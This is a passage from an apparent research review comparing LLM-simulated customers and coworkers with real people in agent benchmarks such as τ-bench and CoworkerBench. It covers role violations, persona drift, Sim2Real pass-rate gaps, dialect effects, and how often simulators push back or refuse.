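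Much of the contrast with UserProxyBench comes from what each team counts. The CoworkerBench audit counts a violation towards the 2.9% only if the auditing model can name the check that the violation might have changed and the action the agent took because of it. A coworker who answers a question before the agent asks it has broken a rule, but the violation doesn't count if the agent would have learned the same facts anyway. The audit therefore leaves out much of the premature disclosure that dominates Jain and Sandhu's results.

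In *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. Two people reviewed each conversation for the customer's errors and separated those that made the task impossible to complete from harmless ones.

| Test | Runs with any role violation | Runs with a violation that could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 47% | 13% |
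| τ²-bench, retail | 40% | 12% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 16% | 6% |
| UserProxyBench | about 27% | about 5% (goal deviation only) |
| CoworkerBench | not published | 2.9% |

The UserProxyBench percentages are calculated from its published scores and counts, and the 5% assumes that each goal deviation occurred in a different run. The three tests define a harmful violation differently, so the figures in the right-hand column are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap between 24.4% and 2.9% shrinks a good deal when both figures include only violations that threaten the result.

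The tasks may explain part of the remaining difference. A τ-bench customer is the only person in the conversation, speaks first and has all the information the agent needs, so a customer who forgets the goal usually ruins the run. A coworker in CoworkerBench is one of several and often doesn't affect most of the checks.

Tighter control is a plausible explanation too, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the telecom part of *τ²-bench*, the customer operates a simulated phone and can read its actual status instead of making one up. The team credits this design for the lower error rate there. In UserProxyBench, however, all seven simulator models had their lowest fidelity in telecom. The two studies used different simulator models and graders, so both results could be right. A simulated phone limits what the customer can do and see, but it can't stop him from giving his number too early or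 falsely claiming to have pressed a button. CoworkerBench's orchestrator has a similar limit, since it leaves most of the wording to the model. Bank-World addresses disclosure more directly, with a program that releases each fact only on request.

No study has varied how tightly simulated people are controlled while keeping the tasks and the counting method the same. Barres and colleagues could partly answer this question with their existing data, because their audit marks every broken rule, whether or not it affected a check. Publishing that total would show whether their simulated coworkers give away as much information as the customers in UserProxyBench.

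### Persona drift

The tests above count violations in fairly short runs. Longer conversations add another problem, persona drift, in which a model gradually loses the character it is playing.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, judge models that had not seen the persona rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any reminder of the persona, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Judging by the rate of the later decline, about eight of those twenty points had been lost by the eighth turn.

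Reminders helped but did not stop the drift. When the researchers repeated the full persona three times during the conversation, the average still ended at 13.2. The most effective method, new instructions aimed at whichever symptoms had faded, brought it to 18.9. Some of the decline may be natural, since a student who has described the worst lesson of the day may move on to calmer subjects. The experiment had no real students for comparison.

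Research in this area commonly gives two explanations for why models drift out of role. As the conversation grows, the persona makes up less and less of the text the model works from. Training also favours agreeable, helpful replies, which pulls the model away from characters who are neither. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a related argument, that a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most when no human is in the conversation, as in a simulated office.

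Models may drift less in work conversations than in personal ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects and found only slight drift in coding and writing, but marked drift in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. However, it measured how far a model moved away from its usual assistant persona, whereas the main danger for a simulated colleague is moving towards that persona. Leins and colleagues suggest that in task-focused conversations the other person's requests keep reminding the model of its role, though they didn't test this.

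If they are right, a model should portray a character's job more consistently than her temperament. A request for a slot in the schedule reminds the model that it is playing a sales manager, but not that she is impatient and distrusts AI. A stubborn colleague might therefore become more agreeable as the day goes on, and an agent that wrote to her ten times would find her milder than an agent that wrote once. Persistence would then appear to work better than it does with real people.

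The risk of a persona fading is probably moderate over a single simulated workday. In CoworkerBench, agents averaged between 16 and 67 turns per run, depending on the model and its settings. Those turns included work on files as well as messages to about five coworkers, so few coworkers are likely to have spoken as often as the student, who had 14 turns. The simulator model also receives the coworker's persona and instructions each time the coworker gets a turn, but this doesn't guarantee that the persona will hold. The student's persona faded even though it was in place throughout the conversation.

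Staying in role would be harder over a simulated week. If a simulated coworker keeps the full history, the persona becomes a tiny part of a very long text. Starting afresh each morning restores the persona's influence, but the coworker then forgets what it promised the day before unless the designer supplies notes. Such notes can help a simulator keep to its goal. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, the assistant's style made little difference once the simulator kept track of its own attempts. It is unclear whether notes also preserve a difficult temperament, and none of these experiments followed a simulated colleague through a full working week.

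A week-long test would also need a suitable way to measure drift. *SPASM* (2026) asks the simulated person the same questions about concerns, emotions and motivation at intervals, and calculates how far the answers have moved from the first ones. But Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered direct questions in character after their behaviour in conversation had drifted. A simulated manager might still describe herself as strict on Friday while approving requests she would have refused on Monday. Giving her comparable requests on both days would be a better test.

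## Do agents score differently when real people replace simulated ones?

A simulated customer can follow all its instructions and still be easier to serve than a person. Two teams have measured the difference with τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a program checks the database after each conversation. They replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent and the tasks the same. In both experiments, the agent did somewhat worse with people on average. But the size of the drop depended heavily on the simulator model, and in one experiment the agent did better with people on the hardest tasks.

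### A human customer for every task

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a customer's instruction, chatted with the agent, GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey about it. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The team also had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent. The term "Sim2Real gap" comes from robotics, where it means the drop in performance when a robot trained in simulation starts work in the real world.

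The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulator models, up to 77.8%. That 14.2 pp difference is too large to be chance, which could account for roughly 4 pp either way in a sample of 495 conversations. It is about as wide as the 15.2 pp spread that Jain and Sandhu got by changing only the simulator model. But 77.8% is the highest figure among 27 general-purpose models, so the typical gap is smaller. The four remaining models, which their developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation, all produced pass rates below the 63.6% with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

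One retail task, in which a customer wants to return an air purifier, illustrates where the extra passes may come from. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to try again after an authentication error, and later couldn't say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The team chose this example to illustrate a pattern, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

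A quality check probably made the human customers look a little more like the simulated ones. GPT-5 read each conversation and rejected participants who had not played the role properly or had rushed the survey. In a sample of 51 that one author also judged, it rejected 15, including six that the author would have kept. Some filtering is fair, because a participant who ignores the instructions will fail a task with only one correct ending, whatever the agent does. But filtering also removes careless customers, whom real shops have to serve.

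### The Dice coefficient and the User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues also measured how real and simulated customers talked, along four dimensions. Communication style covers the length, politeness and variety of the customer's messages. Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early. Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty. Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. A program counted these features using word lists and text patterns. For example, it counted a message as polite if it contained "please" or "thanks".

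For each behaviour, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient turns two frequencies into a score between 0 and 100. If M is the frequency for the simulator model and H the frequency for people, then

Dice = 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a similarity score of 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 47.6. A score of 100 would mean that both were polite equally often. The same calculation for three other behaviours shows how much a single model's similarity to people varies from one behaviour to another.

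| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Changes of plan | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |

The Dice coefficient depends only on the ratio between the two frequencies. A simulated customer that was polite in about 4.8% of its turns would get the same 47.6 as GPT-4o, although it would be polite much less often than people and GPT-4o is polite much more often. Rare behaviours also count as much as common ones. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of their turns and GPT-5-mini never did. This gives a Dice value of zero, although the difference would hardly affect an agent.

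The User-Sim Index is the average of six numbers. Four are the average Dice values for the four dimensions. The fifth is 100 minus the calibration error, which is the gap in percentage points between the agent's pass rates with simulated customers and with people. To calculate this error, the team sorts the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averages the absolute gaps at each level. The sixth number measures how closely a model's survey ratings match those of participants.

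DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to people overall, with an index of 76.0, the average of its scores on six dimensions. Comparing the participants with one another, in three separate groups, gives 92.7, a realistic ceiling. Communication style was by far DeepSeek's weakest dimension, at 45.1 against 87.4 between people. Generally stronger models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Claude Opus 4 had an index of 59.2, while the small and cheap GPT-4o-mini reached 72.1.

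### Resembling people and reproducing their scores

A simulator that scores as more lifelike on the index doesn't necessarily predict an agent's pass rate more accurately, according to Zhou and colleagues' figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes among the general-purpose models, 60.3, yet its calibration error was 8.1 pp, the same as the error between the groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index, had an error of 11.9 pp.

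Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found the same separation when they reused 483 of the human conversations with other simulator models. The agent's pass rate was 61% with people. The rate differed by 9 percentage points when GPT-5.4 Mini played a plain simulated customer, and by 21 points when Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did. Evidently, no fixed correction would turn a simulated score into a human one. Adding a persona to make the customer more human often made the match worse. One method that scored well on naturalness widened the gap from 9 to 22 points with GPT-5.4 Mini and from 21 to 34 points with Gemini.

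They also checked whether the agent passed the same tasks with simulated customers as with people, using a score on which perfect agreement is 1. The plain simulators scored 0.56 with either of those models, while random guessing at the right overall pass rate would score about 0.50. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two people given the same task won't always get the same result either. The comparison has no figure for how well one person predicts another. Still, an agent's failure on a particular task with a simulated customer is poor evidence that it would have failed with a person.

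A paper by another team, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the Sim2Real measurements by sabotaging simulated users. It introduced ten faults, such as giving users the wrong goal, removing their requirements, switching their language or telling them to approve broken work, and checked whether each one reliably lowered the users' scores compared with those of intact users. The measurements adapted from Sim2Real detected none of the ten faults, while three rival sets each detected five or six. The simulated users were building apps and documents with an agent, not shopping, so the Sim2Real measurements were being used outside their original setting. But the result fits their design, because they compare the habits of a whole group, and a group of simulated customers can have roughly human habits while individual customers ask for the wrong thing.

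All four behavioural dimensions also measure level fidelity. Even the error reaction score is based on how many frustrated or accusing words the customer uses across the whole conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. A simulated customer who used such words at random, but as often as real people do, would get full marks. The experiment doesn't show whether simulated customers get angrier when the agent gives them reason to, which is a question of effect fidelity.

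### Kinder ratings, and a prompt that backfired

Simulated people can also judge agents, and Zhou and colleagues found that their ratings were mostly higher than real people's. They had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants, about the same conversations. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale that spans only two points, from "no" to "yes". Its overall score was higher by 18% of the scale, and it also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. It gave slightly lower ratings than people only on whether the agent had completed the task. An average satisfaction score from a simulated customer would therefore poorly predict what real customers report.

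People also disagreed with the test's own program. They considered the task done in 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failed, and considered 33% of those it marked as passed to be failures or only partial successes. The program may still be right in these cases, since a customer can't see the database and may believe a refund went through when it didn't. But a pass rate of 63.6% doesn't measure the share of satisfied customers.

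Prompting GPT-5-mini to act more like a person made it a worse stand-in overall. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. The new prompt asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and get frustrated at errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The model became no more emotional, and it used even more of the long dashes that people almost never type.

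Part of that drop comes from how the index treats rare behaviours. Emotional turns fell from 1.3%, the human rate, to 0.7%, which alone lowers the Dice value for emotion from 100 to 70. The larger calibration error can't be dismissed this way, because it concerns the agent's results directly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that trying one prompt on one small model doesn't rule out a better prompt. But the result does show that a list of human habits is not enough, and that a prompt written to make customers more difficult has to be tested against people like any other prompt.

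### Participants from four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulated customers stand in for some people better than others. They used only the retail half of τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. First, they had the agent attempt all 115 retail tasks with each of four models as the customer. It passed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent was the same each time, so it doesn't explain the spread of almost 9 percentage points.

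The comparison with people used 18 tasks, chosen by how often GPT-4o had passed them in five attempts with a simulated customer: three it had never passed, three it had passed once, and so on up to three it had always passed. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) aged 55 or over, of whom the researchers found only 22. Each person did two harder tasks and two easier ones. The researchers removed names and personality traits from the instructions and asked participants to behave naturally.

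On these 18 tasks, the agent passed 50.0% of its runs with the simulated customer and 45.2% with Americans. This gap of about 5 percentage points is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With Americans, the agent passed 30.8% of its runs on tasks it had never passed in simulation, but only 39.0% on tasks it had passed three times out of five. The average error across the six levels of difficulty was 15.1 percentage points.

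Some of the mismatch on the hardest tasks could come from the way the team chose them. A task with a true pass rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about one time in six. If such tasks land in the "never passed" group, the agent will seem to do better with people even if its true pass rate is the same. Each difficulty level also has only three tasks. The overestimate on moderately hard tasks is more convincing, because chance should have pushed toward an underestimate there. The agent passed about 68% of all retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so tasks with a result of 60% were, if anything, slightly easier than they looked.

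The table shows the pass rate for each group of participants and the simulated customer's average error as a stand-in for that group. SAE stands for Standard American English.

| Participants | Agent's pass rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| United States, SAE, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 pp |
| United States, SAE, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 pp |
| United States, SAE, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 pp |
| United States, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 pp |
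| United States, AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 pp |
| United States, AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 pp |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 pp |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 pp |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 pp |

Across all ages, the agent passed 50.6% of the time with SAE speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues estimate that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAVE speakers (log-odds coefficient 0.61, p < 0.001). Among people aged 55 and over, the odds were about 3.5 times as high, though that estimate depends on the group of 22. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

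All the SAE speakers were white and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The agent's 50.0% pass rate with the simulated customer was almost exactly its pass rate with SAE speakers, but more than 10 percentage points above its pass rate with AAVE speakers. Whatever the cause, a company that tested only in simulation would have had no sign that its agent served some customers much worse than others.

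Prompting gave mixed results here too. When the team told GPT-4o to use polite phrases sparingly, the average error fell by 4.9 pp for AAVE speakers and 6.2 pp for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 pp for SAE speakers. Eleven of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 pp for India, barely changed it for Nigeria, and increased it by 8.6 pp for Kenya.

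### Is the simulated score too high or too low?

In both experiments, the simulated customers were too polite, and the overall pass rate tended to be lower with real people. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, against 19.9% for people, and asked questions almost twice as often. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) did not measure a pass rate, but it found the same politeness in a more extreme form. It compared 2,124 conversations from 146 people who wanted help with planning trips, meals, gifts or lessons with 1,856 from simulated users. The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations, against 4.7% for people, and promised to follow the advice in 95.6%, against 13.6% for people. The GPT models that played these users are old by now, but a simulated coworker who promises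 to do whatever the agent suggests would be a serious flaw in an organisational test.

The two studies disagree about the hardest tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as generally easier for agents than working with real people, whereas Seshadri and colleagues found it harder on the tasks their agent always failed in simulation. The mix of tasks may explain much of the difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent had failed half of the 18 tasks in most of its simulated runs, and such tasks are a much smaller share of the full benchmark. The agents also differed, with one study using GPT-5.2 and the other the much weaker GPT-4o.

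Another explanation, which neither team tested, is that simulated customers vary less than real ones. Five people will word a request in five ways, and one wording may help the agent succeed where the others don't. A single model will word it much the same way every time, so the agent tends to pass every time or fail every time, which would make individual tasks look too easy or too hard. Scores would be too high on a benchmark full of tasks that agents mostly pass, but could be too high or too low on one that keeps mainly hard tasks. CoworkerBench is closer to the second kind, because it includes only tasks that at least one model failed during development.

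The causes of failure differed too. *Lost in Simulation* examines 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. With simulated customers, it attributes 48.9% of the failures to the agent alone and 40.0% to the customer alone. With real people, it attributes 24.5% to the agent and 62.2% to the customer, because people misunderstood the task or did only part of it. So a developer who studies simulated failures will mostly look for the agent's errors in carrying out a request, but the larger problem with real people may be that the agent didn't notice they had left something out.

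Many benchmark readers only want to know which agent is best, and an error that affected all agents equally wouldn't change that. Neither experiment can show whether the error is equal, because each tested only one agent with people. The nearest evidence comes from *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle upset people. Its ranking of models correlated with human participants' ranking at 0.82 when Qwen3-Max played the upset person and at 0.70 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Agreement was good overall, but two models from the middle of the simulated rankings came first and second with people, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 fell several places. Simulation can probably separate strong agents from weak ones, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two that score within a few points of each other.

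### Participants are not customers either

The people in both τ-bench experiments didn't have the problems they brought to the agent, such as a broken air purifier. They were acting from a description in a panel beside the chat. This could bias the human pass rate in either direction.

Participants acting as customers may have made the agent's job harder than real customers would. A shopper who wants a red luggage set won't forget the color, but a participant who skimmed a long paragraph of instructions might. Many of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on the customer could be of this kind. If so, part of the gap between simulated and human customers arises because models read instructions more carefully than participants do, and that part is a poor guide to how real shoppers behave.

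Paid participants, however, tend to be patient. The best evidence is old and comes from a Pittsburgh telephone service for bus times, used by recruited testers and by the public. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) estimated that 39 recruited students and others from a university completed 80.7% of their calls, compared with 67% for the public, even though one of the recruits' three tasks needed a change of bus, which the system couldn't handle properly. The recruits stayed on the line longer and talked more, while real callers interrupted more and asked for help more often.

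Three years later, researchers ran three competing systems for the same service. Black, Burger and colleagues (2011), in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, report that one system completed 89.4% of calls from speech researchers but only 64.6% of calls from the public. Another fell only from 74.6% to 71.9%, which moved it into first place. Much of the difference came from speech recognition, which got worse with real callers and hurt some systems more than others. Text chat doesn't use speech recognition, so the size of these drops doesn't carry over to it. The change in ranking is still a warning for tests with simulated people, because it happened even though both groups of callers were human.

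Paid testers also have no stake in the outcome. *Beyond Turing* (2019), an account of building agents for real users, notes that they finish the task they are given but don't insist on a particular outcome, even when their scenario calls for it. People with a real decision to make can behave differently. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real parents in sales conversations whose outcome was known. The simulator, a Claude model, matched parents who eventually bought to within a tenth of a stage in the buying process, but placed those who didn't buy 0.4 of a stage too far along. Where a real parent wrote "busy" or "no thanks" and stopped replying, the simulated one kept considering the purchase. Participants in the τ-bench experiments had little reason to leave like that, so a comparison with them would understate this fault.

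The excess politeness, at least, also appears when models are compared with real customers instead of actors. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with records of real ones and found the real customers more direct, more emotional and often confrontational after a failed delivery or bad service. Real customers are likely to be clearer than participants about what they want and less willing to put up with an agent that doesn't provide it. It is unknown which difference affects the pass rate more, though the bus service suggests that it is the lower tolerance.

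### From customers to coworkers

A colleague differs from a customer in ways that none of these experiments covers. She has a boss, and may not be free to accept the agent's proposal even if she likes it. She remembers the agent's earlier mistakes, such as sending her the wrong figures, and if the report is late, she has to explain why. The participants in these experiments met the agent once, as strangers, and lost nothing if it failed.

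How well this evidence applies to simulated colleagues depends on the colleague's job. It applies best to those who mainly supply information. People in both studies wrote short messages and often left things out for no strategic reason, and there is little reason to think they are more thorough when writing to coworkers. Test designers should therefore expect a simulator model without special instructions to give a fuller answer than a busy finance director would. The experiments are some help for colleagues who give orders, because real managers also forget requirements and mention them late, but a manager can return to the subject the next day and a τ-bench customer can't. The experiments provide almost no evidence about colleagues who put pressure on the agent, because the customers had no authority over it and no reason to bear a grudge, and their occasional anger was at most a reaction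 to bad service.

Even the direction of the error may differ between benchmarks. τ-bench gives its simulated customer fairly light instructions, so the model falls back on its own helpful habits. CoworkerBench's prompt discourages those habits, and the professionals who tried it often found the simulated coworkers terser than real ones, which may make them harder to get information from. Replacing them with people could therefore raise an agent's score for gathering information but lower it in situations where the simulated coworkers are too forgiving. These errors could offset each other and leave the overall score about right, as nearly happened in *Lost in Simulation*.

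Measuring how real people would change scores on office tests would take records of several colleagues working with agents over days in a shared workspace. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which tests agents alongside simulated teammates, calls for such data and warns that its own teammates may vary less than people in initiative and strategy. Until that data exists, the 14-percentage-point difference from τ-bench is best treated as evidence that replacing the people can change a score substantially, not as a correction to apply to an office test.

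## Do simulated people disagree, mislead and refuse as real people do?

Someone paid to act as a customer has little reason to argue, dodge a question or walk away. Records of real meetings, chatbot conversations and sales show how often people do these things when they have a stake in the outcome. Comparisons with all three kinds of record suggest that simulated people are too cooperative in only some respects. Models leave out most of the evasion and vagueness of a real meeting, but some dispute what an assistant says far more often than real users do.

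### What happens in real meetings

*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations with real ones, using 300 excerpts from transcripts of debates and of business, academic and government meetings. For each excerpt, a model received a description of the participants, a summary of the conversation so far and the latest 30 turns, and then wrote the next 30 turns for all the participants. A judge model, o4-mini, used a framework called CoCoEval to count ten behaviours in the simulated turns and in the 30 turns that the real people had spoken.

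Five of the behaviours are inconsistent, meaning that they contradict the facts or earlier statements, or add nothing new. The other five are uncollaborative because they hold up the group's progress. For example, a speaker who is asked whether a policy will raise taxes might evade the question by talking about supporting families. The table shows the average number of turns with each behaviour. The model wrote one turn at a time, which is closest to how a simulated coworker works.

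| Behaviour, per 30 turns | People | GPT-4.1, plain prompt | GPT-4.1, trained on real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting oneself | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| False statement | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Needless detail | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Persistent disagreement | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Interruption | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
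| Going off topic | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Evasive answer | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

When the prompt asked only for a human-like conversation, the five uncollaborative behaviours together occurred 0.51 times per simulated excerpt, compared with 3.87 times among people. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that inconsistent behaviour is also much rarer in simulations, but this holds only when the model writes all 30 turns at once. When it writes one turn at a time, it repeats itself and adds needless detail so often that its total for inconsistent behaviour exceeds the human one. In one set of formal debates, GPT-4.1 also disagreed too much. Its speakers persistently rejected a position 1.40 times per excerpt, compared with 0.34 times for real debaters.

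The judge model probably exaggerates the gap. In a sample of 36 conversations, it found 42 turns with unclear intent and 38 evasive answers, while five human annotators found about 10 and 17 on average. These two behaviours make up two thirds of the uncollaborative behaviour counted for real people. But the same judge found neither in GPT-4.1's plain conversations, so real people clearly do behave this way more often.

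Telling the models to show these behaviours did not fix the problem. The new prompt listed all ten and asked the models to show them as often as they had occurred in the conversation so far. The judge also rated each conversation's collaborativeness from 1 to 10, and real conversations averaged 5.7. With the new prompt, GPT-4.1's rating fell from 8.6 to 1.3 when it wrote one turn at a time, but stayed at 9.4 when it wrote all 30 turns at once. GPT-5.1 came fairly close to the human rating, with 4.5, but partly because its characters constantly misunderstood each other. In one of its meetings, for example, a professor says he isn't proposing a certain change, and a colleague then asks whether they will be making it.

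Training GPT-4.1 on real conversations brought its cooperativeness rating to 5.7, the same as the human rating, but it repeated itself about five times as often as people do. A model can therefore match people's cooperativeness score while behaving unlike them. The models in this comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such a prompt better.

### Pushback on an assistant

CoCoEval measures level fidelity because it counts how often a behaviour occurs, regardless of what prompted it. Huang tested effect fidelity with WildChat, an archive of real ChatGPT conversations, using those in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, read the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A judge model labelled a message as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had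 said, or insisted on their original position.

The main sample has 1,777 conversations in which both the real and the simulated user replied. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna did so after 27.1% of both. The stance gap, D, compares how much the assistant's stance changes each group's behaviour:

D = (S_C − S_E) − (R_C − R_E)

S and R are the pushback rates of simulated and real users, and C and E stand for challenges and endorsements. For GPT-6 Luna, D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −17 to −8). A simulator with perfect effect fidelity would have a D of zero even if it pushed back too often, as long as the excess was the same for challenges and endorsements, because it would then cancel out. The last column of the table shows the average excess across the two.

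| Who replies | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | D | Excess pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | −12 pp | +12.8 pp |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | −4 pp | +15.9 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | +5 pp | +26.1 pp |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | +8 pp | +18.2 pp |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | −5 pp | −5.0 pp |

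Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to the assistant's stance roughly as much as people do, but pushed back far more often. Like the invented manager B, they have better effect fidelity than level fidelity. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was less argumentative than real users. The Claude models replied to just 200 conversations, so their values of D are rough.

GPT-6 Luna's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After the assistant's challenges, GPT-6 Luna pushed back 21.1% of the time when a judge model considered the assistant's position correct and 48.8% when it considered the position incorrect. After the assistant's endorsements, the rates were 16.2% and 58.1%. Real users' rates differed much less, at 19.3% and 23.8% after challenges and 7.2% and 12.2% after endorsements. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black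 hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user repeated the claim, while GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

A simulated manager that behaved like this would be a poor test of whether an agent gives in to pressure. It would mostly object when the agent had made a mistake and should give in, whereas real managers also insist when they are wrong.

The size of D depends on what counts as pushback. GPT-6 Luna responded to 21.2% of challenges by saying that the assistant had misread the request, while real users did so 5.7% of the time. Huang labels these replies as repairs, not pushback, but a model that reviewed 40 of them judged that about half were reworded insistence. If 30% to 50% of all the repairs are counted as pushback, D shrinks to between −8 and −5 points, and if all of them are counted, it becomes slightly positive. D was also near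 zero with one of two alternative judge models. GPT-6 Luna's sensitivity to correctness is a more robust result, because it remained under every definition Huang tried.

Huang tried two fixes. The first showed GPT-6 Luna what real users had written in three similar conversations where the assistant took the same stance. GPT-6 Luna then pushed back after 24.0% of the assistant's challenges and 23.5% of its endorsements. Its overall rate of pushback improved, but its reaction to the assistant's stance did not. Three random examples worked about as well, which suggests that models learn from examples how users write but not when they object.

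The other fix was an instruction to GPT-6 Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Its pushback rate then differed by 12 points depending on whether the assistant agreed, close to the 10-point difference for real users in the same conversations. But this was largely because GPT-6 Luna corrected the user it was playing less often. When the assistant endorsed that user's incorrect position, pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. When the assistant made a challenge that the judge considered wrong, pushback stayed at about 52%. The prompt also named the cue that the test measured, so GPT-6 Luna may simply have followed an instruction.

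### Customers who don't buy

Refusal matters most when someone has a real decision to make. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* uses 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents seeking a partner for their adult child. A verified payment followed in 793 of them. At three points in a conversation, a Claude model received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages into five stages, from resisting to deciding to buy.

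Among parents who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Parents were considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. However, 4.3% of messages were at the deciding stage in both cases, so the simulation did not produce extra sales.

The difference was largest after a sales pitch. Real parents considered the purchase in 45.3% of their replies to a pitch, and simulated parents in 75.2%. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who trained a sales agent on these simulated parents would reward it for pitching too much.

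Telling the simulated parents that they could be uninterested, curt or impatient removed most of the error for those who didn't buy, but made those who did buy seem too reluctant. The gap between the two groups' errors fell only from 0.304 to 0.285 of a stage, and the paper concludes that prompting can't solve the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. The simulator has no information about who will buy, and the group that didn't buy is partly made up of parents whose next message was cooler than the conversation had suggested. A simulator that wrote what a typical parent would write next would therefore seem too keen compared with the parents who didn't buy and too reluctant compared with those who did.

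When the two groups are weighted by their real shares, the instruction reduces the average error from 0.31 of a stage to 0.02. The instruction may therefore have worked well, but the paper doesn't report whether the instructed parents also reacted more realistically to a pitch.

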